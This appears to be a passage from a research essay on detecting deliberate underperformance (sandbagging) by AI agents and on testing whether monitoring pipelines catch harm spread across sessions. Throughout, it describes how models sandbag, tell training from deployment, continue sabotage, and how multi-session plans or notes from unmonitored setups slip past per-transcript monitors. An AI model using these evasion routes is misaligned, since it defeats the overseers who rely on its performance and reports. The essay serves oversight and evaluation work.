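An agent with an empty memory store may also infer that it is in a test and behave differently, so the replacement memory should look like that of an agent that has been working for months.

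### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose an overseer compares two groups of tasks, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. They want at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of independent tasks needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

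| Drop in success rate | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 72% | about 445 |
| 80% to 76% | about 1,700 |
| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 |

Because the formula squares the size of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. With three memory conditions, detecting a four-point drop takes about 5,100 runs, or about a third more if the overseer wants the 5% limit to cover all three comparisons together.

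Running the same tasks in every condition can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed. Agents that start from a frozen store don't remember earlier attempts, so repeating a task gives them no advantage. The test then depends only on tasks whose outcome differs between conditions. If 8% of tasks succeed only without the agent's notes and 4% succeed only with them, about 590 tasks are enough to detect the four-point drop in success rate.

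Some researchers count only questions that the model has already answered correctly. *White Box Control at UK AISI* classifies an answer as sandbagged only if the model gets it right normally and wrong when told to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) selects questions similarly to test whether models do worse when they believe a test measures dangerous abilities. This removes questions that are too hard for the model, but it can also make accuracy drop by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about a fifth of the selected questions wrong the second time even if it isn't trying to underperform. The overseer therefore needs a second ordinary run for comparison.

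The table also assumes independent results. An overseer who wants to study how underperformance develops has to let each agent keep adding to its memory, and sessions with a common history tend to succeed or fail together. By the formula for effective sample size given earlier, 20 histories of 84 sessions each are equivalent to only about 326 independent sessions if the correlation within each history is 0.05. Adding histories helps much more than making each one longer. An overseer who wants to check the results after every session also needs one of the sequential tests described earlier.

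### What a four-point drop costs

If a code-review agent catches 76 of every 100 bugs instead of 80, the number it misses rises from 20 to 24, an increase of 20%. For a company whose developers write 10,000 bugs a year, that is 400 more in the finished product. Most will probably be harmless, but the agent may favor harmful bugs when choosing which to let through.

An agent's average success rate can hide a severe failure on one kind of task. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its ordinary tasks but fails every safety-related one will average 76% if safety work makes up 5% of its tasks. An overseer would need about 1,700 tasks per group to detect the drop from 80% to 76%, but only about seven per group if they tested safety tasks separately. They would need to choose the category beforehand, because testing 20 categories at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average.

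In safety research, small drops in performance can also build up over a project. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and works only if all of them succeed. Lowering each step's success rate from 98% to 96% reduces the experiment's chance of success from 82% to 66%. Researchers may then abandon a good safety method because it performed poorly in a careless test.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice deliberate underperformance by reading an agent's work. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) presents three case studies of agents doing alignment research, and argues that researchers need tools to inspect such runs and judge whether the results are useful. Redwood Research's *research sabotage in ml codebases* tested whether frontier models and people assisted by models could catch flaws deliberately introduced into nine research projects. Neither did so reliably. Reviewers would have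 no such flaw to find if an agent never suggested the better experiment.

The sample sizes above don't help much with this kind of work, because they apply only to tasks with a clear right answer. An overseer can measure how many known bugs an agent finds, but not how often it fails to think of a good research idea.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators can identify models that underperform. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless their input contained a "password", which let the researchers verify their true ability. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators. A second team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

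In the first phase, this team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and it recommended only one model for deployment, which was sandbagging on most of the tests. That model's creators had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked genuine.

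The team then had 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. The team ran out of time to try it on every task, and classified two of the five models correctly.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and Bloom explain that a model that underperforms until given a password was hard to distinguish from an honest model that needs better instructions, because both do better under some conditions than others. They also report that adding random noise to a model's weights was unreliable on their models, though it had worked better on models told to underperform. The game used one team of investigators and tests with clear answers, so it can't provide detection rates or show how investigators would do on open-ended research.

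The game also excluded small drops. A model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 points lower without its password and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions. Benign models could score up to 5 points lower than the models they came from. A four-point drop would therefore have passed as benign, and it couldn't have reached significance on 100 questions anyway. Even if four answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, the exact paired test gives a 12.5% probability of a result that uneven occurring by chance.

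### Restoring performance instead of detecting the loss

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. Removing it through training requires a level of access that outside testers often don't have, and correct examples, which are hard to obtain for work that nobody can fully check.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests training with imperfect supervisors on mathematics, science and coding problems. Combining examples with rewards reliably restored performance as long as the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment. When it could, it could do well in training and continue sandbagging afterwards. With a very weak supervisor, the model's ability to make this distinction reduced the share of ability recovered from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to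 60% in science, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*.

Persistent memory could make this condition much harder to meet. Months of stored notes about real customers are a good sign to an agent that it is deployed, and an empty memory store suggests that it is in training. Developers may need to train agents with realistic memory stores, including some from actual use, which raises the privacy problems discussed earlier.

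Other tests look for patterns in wrong answers. Someone who knows nothing about a multiple-choice test should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small models told to underperform. The models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test missed them. It would also miss an agent that scores 76% instead of 80%, because 76% is still well above chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studies the preference for certain positions as a possible warning sign, but notes that a more capable model could imitate an honest pattern of answers.

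### Tests over a series of results

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing sandbagging over many sessions. In its simulation, an agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and fails the evaluation if its total score reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, it can later act freely. The agent's best strategy is to track its total and underperform when necessary, so each result depends on earlier ones.

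A likelihood ratio test compared the sandbagging strategy with that of an honest agent that has almost no dangerous ability. The comparison did not involve any language models. When the limit was lenient, the test could separate the two almost perfectly, because the sandbagging agent scored highly at first and held back later. When the limit was strict, the agent had to hold back almost from the beginning, and the test became nearly useless. An overseer who looks for a sudden fall in performance may therefore miss an agent that has never shown its full ability. The test also requires the exact probabilities of both strategies, which nobody has for a real agent.

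In more recent tests, AISI gave language models safety research tasks in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7 Preview. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its reasoning didn't match what it did or told the user. None of the models started sabotage without prompting, although all of them sometimes completed only part of a task. A memory store could pass on unfinished sabotage in a similar way, but these tests didn't use one.

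No one appears to have published a test of sandbagging detection in agents with persistent memory. The three-way comparison is a reasonable design, but its recall and false positive rate have not been measured.

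## Testing whether the monitoring works

An overseer can measure how well monitoring works by planting cases with known answers and counting how many reach a person who responds correctly. AI companies already do part of this by giving a monitor transcripts that contain a harmful action and counting how often it flags them. But this tests only the first stage, and it treats each transcript as a complete case.

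The evidence comes from staged misbehavior, companies' own counts, and real incidents in which agents cheated on tests or overstepped their tasks. None of it involves an agent known to have a long-term hostile plan.

### Why good scores at each stage mislead

Suppose a company runs its monitor, a filter and a human review team in series. The monitor flags 90% of harmful cases, the filter keeps 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they receive. The share that the whole pipeline catches is

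$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.432,$$

or about 43%. The company could truthfully say that its monitor catches 90% of attacks, although its staff would never act on more than half of them.

Even this multiplication works only if the company measures each later stage on the cases that the earlier stages passed on. Suppose three teams each test their own stage on the same 100 cases, and the stages miss 10, 40 and 20 of them. The pipeline catches 30 cases if no two stages miss the same one, and 60 if the misses overlap as much as possible. The company can't work out from the stage scores alone where in that range the pipeline falls, so it has to send cases through the whole pipeline.

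A live test also shows whether the monitor is running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 human contractors generated some 133 million exchanges there. One planted request sent through the platform would have shown that the classifiers were off, even if they had passed every laboratory test. Monitoring of AI agents could fail in the same way.

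The later stages have had much less testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 trajectories. That is about one for every 2,000 flags, so recall depends heavily on which flags the filters keep. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that the company occasionally updates its filters without checking how this affects recall.

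Filters can do even more damage when the evidence spans several sessions. If a filter judges each session separately and keeps 60% of them, it keeps both sessions of a two-session case only 36% of the time, assuming independence, and all five sessions of a five-session case about 8% of the time. The reviewer may then receive one odd session without the others needed to understand it.

Random sampling has the same effect. A monitor that reads a quarter of all sessions will read both halves of a two-session case only one time in 16. If the company instead picks a quarter of its projects and reads every session in them, it will read both halves in a quarter of such cases, while reading about the same number of sessions.

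### Planting a case that spans sessions

For the online shop, a test could work like this:

1. Write down the rule, which is that every payment must pass at least one check, and stage the two sessions that together break it.
2. Give each session to the per-transcript monitor by itself. If it flags either one, count the case separately, because catching it doesn't require a cross-session monitor.
3. Make a harmless twin with the same two deletions and the same explanations. In the twin, an earlier change has moved the payment check into a shared library, so payments still pass a check.
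4. Place both versions in ordinary traffic, with realistic gaps between sessions and genuine records of who wrote and read the note.
5. Let every stage run as usual, including the human review. Somebody outside the review team keeps the list of planted cases and a separate lock stops the second deletion from going live.
6. Record where the pipeline lost each case, and what the reviewers did with those that reached them.

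Step 2 matters because a monitor can pass a test meant for joined sessions without joining them. In the first version of Azarafrooz's benchmark, for example, a judge that read one session at a time caught every attack.

The twin shows what the monitor is responding to. If the monitor flags both versions, it may be reacting to deleted checks in general, or to something artificial in the testers' writing. High recall would then be weak evidence that the monitor had detected the connection between the sessions. The twins should include other honest work that looks suspicious, such as long runs of routine approvals and jobs divided between agents.

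Fifty planted cases are enough for a rough estimate of recall. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Estimating the false alarm rate takes more cases. Zero false alarms in 100 harmless groups of sessions is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. For a company with 10,000 such groups a week, that could mean 300 false alarms a week. If its team can review only 50 cases a week, the company would need to test about 600 harmless groups without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the weekly number of false alarms is below 50.

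It can take most of these groups from ordinary traffic, where misbehavior is presumably rare, and have people check whatever the monitor flags. The twins need a separate rate because they are much harder to judge than ordinary work, and averaging the two would hide how the monitor handles them.

Other industries already test their reviewers this way. Pistillo and colleagues point to the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to test products from Anthropic and OpenAI that review an agent's actions. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who work downstream of such monitors.

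### How much harm comes first

A pipeline that catches every case a month late may be worse than one that catches most of them within an hour. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A faster monitor would have made little difference because most of the delay came after human review began.

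When a case spans sessions, the overseer needs to measure from two starting points. Losses are counted from when the second deletion goes live, because the shop starts losing money then. Measuring from the first session, weeks earlier, when the monitor first had evidence to examine, shows whether it warned anyone before the harm began.

The average time to fix a problem has to include missed cases. Suppose the missing check costs the shop $1,200 a day, and a 30-day test includes 50 planted cases. Staff fix 40 of them after one day and never notice the other ten. The average for the cases they caught is one day, or $1,200. If each missed case counts as 30 days, the average over all 50 is 6.8 days, or $8,160. This is still too low because the missed cases would have continued after the test ended.

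Delays also depend on how busy the reviewers are. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. People would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody knows by how much. In at least one test, testers should therefore plant many related cases at once and check whether the system presents them to staff as one incident.

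### What GovAI asks companies to report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what companies publish about monitoring that happens after an agent has acted. It finds that outsiders can't judge from this information how well the monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI works overall. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about such monitoring.

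GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a person. GovAI also points out that although OpenAI's monitoring caught everything employees reported, this is little evidence that it works if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

A monitor can catch every case that employees report and still miss most of the misbehavior. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, 20 of them obviously, and employees report ten of the obvious cases. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and five of the other 80. It has found all ten reported cases and 15 others, but its recall is only 25%.

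GovAI makes five recommendations. They concern attack transcripts and don't mention cases spread over several sessions, but each of them extends naturally:

| What GovAI recommends | What cross-session monitoring would add |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | The share of related groups in which the monitor can read every session |
| Report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review | The share of planted multi-session cases that reach a reviewer with the relevant sessions together |
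| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | The same share for cases in which every session looks harmless alone |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | The time from the first session and from the moment the rule is broken |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that might occur | Realistic memory, shared files and gaps between sessions |

Multiplying the shares from the second and third recommendations gives recall for the whole pipeline, because GovAI defines the reviewers' share as a fraction of the attacks that reach them.

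### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and none at the highest level in real use, according to IT Brief UK. It reads the full history of a conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, reportedly within 30 minutes of the conversation ending. It covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

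These figures show that a company can run a capable monitor on nearly all of its coding traffic without drowning its staff in alerts. They are also some evidence that openly severe misbehavior within one session was rare. How rare depends on the monitor's recall. Let $\lambda$ be the share of sessions with severe misbehavior, $r$ the share of those that the monitor puts at the top level, and $N$ the number of sessions. If the sessions are independent and there are no top-level alerts, then with 95% confidence

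$$\lambda < \frac{3}{Nr}.$$

For 10 million sessions and a recall of 80%, the limit is about four severe sessions in total. With a recall of 1%, it is 300. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of case, its recall $r$ for those cases is zero and the count sets no limit on them.

A plan split into harmless-looking sessions is close to that last case. The zero at the top level is therefore almost no evidence of how often such plans occur, and monitoring another 10 million sessions the same way wouldn't help.

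The 1,000 moderate alerts may be more useful. OpenAI could check whether any of them came from sessions that shared notes, files or credentials. Since many of the alerts came from staff tests, OpenAI presumably knows about some attempts that raised no alert. If it published the number of attempts alongside the number of alerts, outsiders could calculate the monitor's recall.

### What the companies disclose about coverage

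Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a recall figure for harm spread across sessions. Their figures count transcripts, conversations or trajectories. OpenAI's newer system lets an investigating agent read several of an agent's context windows. This system could produce such a figure, but OpenAI has reported only what it does.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of the company's monitors reads 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. Another reads every output with extended reasoning from common agent programs, but not the prompts that led to it. After this summer's incidents, the company expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

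Monitoring that covers most agent activity can still leave a gap. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment of near-complete coverage concerns only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI also claims to cover most settings rather than all. At the AI lab studied in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, unmonitored traffic is concentrated in custom and local setups. An agent in one of those setups could write a note that monitored agents later read. The monitor would record the note's arrival but not its origin, however small the unmonitored share of traffic was.

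Even systems that the monitoring covers can have incomplete records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports an estimate that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the July 2026 incident because containers had reset or runs had ended early. A coverage figure should therefore include how much of each session the log retains.

California's SB 53 offers one way to improve disclosure. It requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies could include results from multi-session tests in these summaries without revealing to the public what their monitoring misses.

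### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

The main weakness of this testing is that someone has to invent the cases. A tester who has read about payment checks will plant cases where a payment check is missing, so the recall figure covers only the kinds of harm the tester thought of.

Testers write synthetic violations because real ones are hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scanner for detecting agents that get hold of a test's answers. People graded transcripts from 0, for no violation, to 3, for a clear violation that led to a pass. They found very few violations, except in one benchmark that gave agents all the code they needed to get around the task, so the developers added synthetic ones. Violations that can't be seen in any single session will be even harder to collect, because a grader has to read the right sessions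 together to notice one.

Models can produce synthetic cases in bulk. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 500 transcripts from a pipeline in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an episode of misbehavior and revises it until Claude Sonnet 4 judges it realistic. The transcripts contain convincing details, such as tool errors and recoveries. But the pipeline selects for what one model judges realistic, which isn't necessarily how a misbehaving agent would act. For a multi-session case, the judge would also have to read all the sessions together, since each could look realistic alone while its notes and dates contradicted those in other sessions. A monitor might then flag the case because of the contradiction and be scored as having found the plan.

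Planted cases probably also overstate how well reviewers detect misbehavior in real use. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Keeping the test schedule secret helps with human reviewers, at least until they learn to recognise the planted cases.

Finally, a good result may not hold for the next model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a METR finding that monitors caught an average of 80% of cases when they could read the agent's reasoning and 52% when they couldn't. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it does write. An unchanged monitor that scored 80% on the older model could therefore do considerably worse on the newer one. Changes to filters, tools or memory can also make an old result obsolete.

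### Tests from real incidents, and testers from outside

One reply to these objections is to base tests on what agents have actually done. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations.

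The July 2026 incident would make a good test. A tester could keep its structure, with one isolated agent leaving a file and another picking it up, but change the store and the task. The test should continue until somebody stops the runs or decides not to, since OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the agents carry on. Testers should also use different incidents to improve a monitor and to test it, which OpenAI did not do when it replayed the July activity. Seeing whether the same monitor catches the next incident would be a more convincing test.

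Test cases based on past incidents can cover misbehavior that a tester might not think of, but they include only misbehavior that somebody noticed. If a kind of multi-session harm has always escaped notice, it won't appear in the incident log, so testers still need to invent cases to cover it.

Outside evaluators can reduce other gaps because they can write cases that the monitoring team hasn't seen and have less reason to stop testing once the results look good. They can also carry lessons between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined its own evaluations with information from several developers and the findings of a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and found previously unknown weaknesses. METR's account doesn't mention any test of escalation or human review,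 so it doesn't show how many cases get through the whole pipeline.

Three weeks is also short for cases whose parts may be weeks apart. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, partly because monitoring systems change quickly. It would let a developer redact sensitive details but not unfavorable findings. Pistillo and colleagues write that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which concerned how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. An outside evaluator's overall recall figure is of limited use to the public if the developer redacts the number and type of planted cases.

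### A checklist for claims about cross-session monitoring

When a developer claims that its monitoring covers behavior across sessions, it should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Which sessions does it join, and how?** The answer should name the memories, files and other shared stores it tracks, and say what happens when one agent's work moves from a monitored system to an unmonitored one.
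2. **How often does the monitor have the whole case?** Coverage of 99% of sessions is not the same as having every session in 99% of related groups.
3. **How many planted cases needed more than one session to detect?** Cases that a per-transcript monitor can catch belong in a separate count.
4. **How many led a person to take the right action?** A flag that a filter discards counts as a miss.
5. **How many harmless cases did it flag?** Ordinary work and suspicious-looking honest work need separate rates, along with the number of alarms that staff can review.
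6. **How much harm came before the fix?** The figure should include the cases that nobody caught.
7. **Who wrote the cases?** The best evidence comes from people outside the monitoring team, who used some incidents that the team had not seen.
8. **What has changed since the test?** If the company has replaced the agent's model, the monitor, a filter or the memory system, it should run the test again before repeating the claim.
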